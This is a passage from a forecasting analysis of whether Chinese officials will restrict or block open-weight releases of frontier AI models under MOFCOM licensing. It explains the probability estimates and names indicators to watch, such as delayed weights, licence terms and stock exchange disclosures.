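| Credible public evidence shows that officials refused, delayed or set conditions on a frontier release | 25% | A lab misses an announced date for its weights; MOFCOM asks for hacking tests with applications |
| A general ban covers open release of frontier models | 4% | A new "prohibited" entry based on size or ability; Chinese repositories remove large models |

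The 75% estimate is the 85% chance that a final catalogue comes out in time, multiplied by a chance of just under 90% that that catalogue still has a threshold for large models and applies it to new open releases.

The 25% comes from three rougher guesses. There is perhaps an 80% chance that a Chinese lab will have a model that seriously worries officials by the end of 2027. If one does, the chance that officials hold back its weights is about 45%. This is well below ChinaTalk's combined figure for staged access and state control, because a lab may restrict the model first, as MiniMax did, leaving officials no release to block. If officials do hold back the weights, the chance that the public learns of it is about 65%. The product is 23%. Irene's view of Chinese secrecy would imply a higher chance that officials hold back the weights and a lower chance that the public finds out.

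A single delayed release would be weak evidence of a refusal, since labs miss dates for many reasons. It would be much stronger evidence if several labs delayed their weights in the same month while still selling API access. DeepSeek has promised to give its reasons for each release in a model card, so its silence would be more suspicious than that of a lab that never explains its decisions. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and might have to disclose in their stock exchange filings a refusal that threatened their business.

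The terms of the automatic licence will probably be the earliest useful sign of whether MOFCOM means to keep its promise. A short form and a fixed deadline, with no grounds for refusal, would suggest that it does. A requirement for safety tests, or a national security clause with no time limit, would make the licence largely discretionary.

After that, the first new open model above 2 trillion parameters will be the clearest test. If the weights appear within days of the launch, as K3's did, the licence is working as MOFCOM described. If the lab offers only hosted access for months, it will matter a great deal whether the lab can explain the delay.
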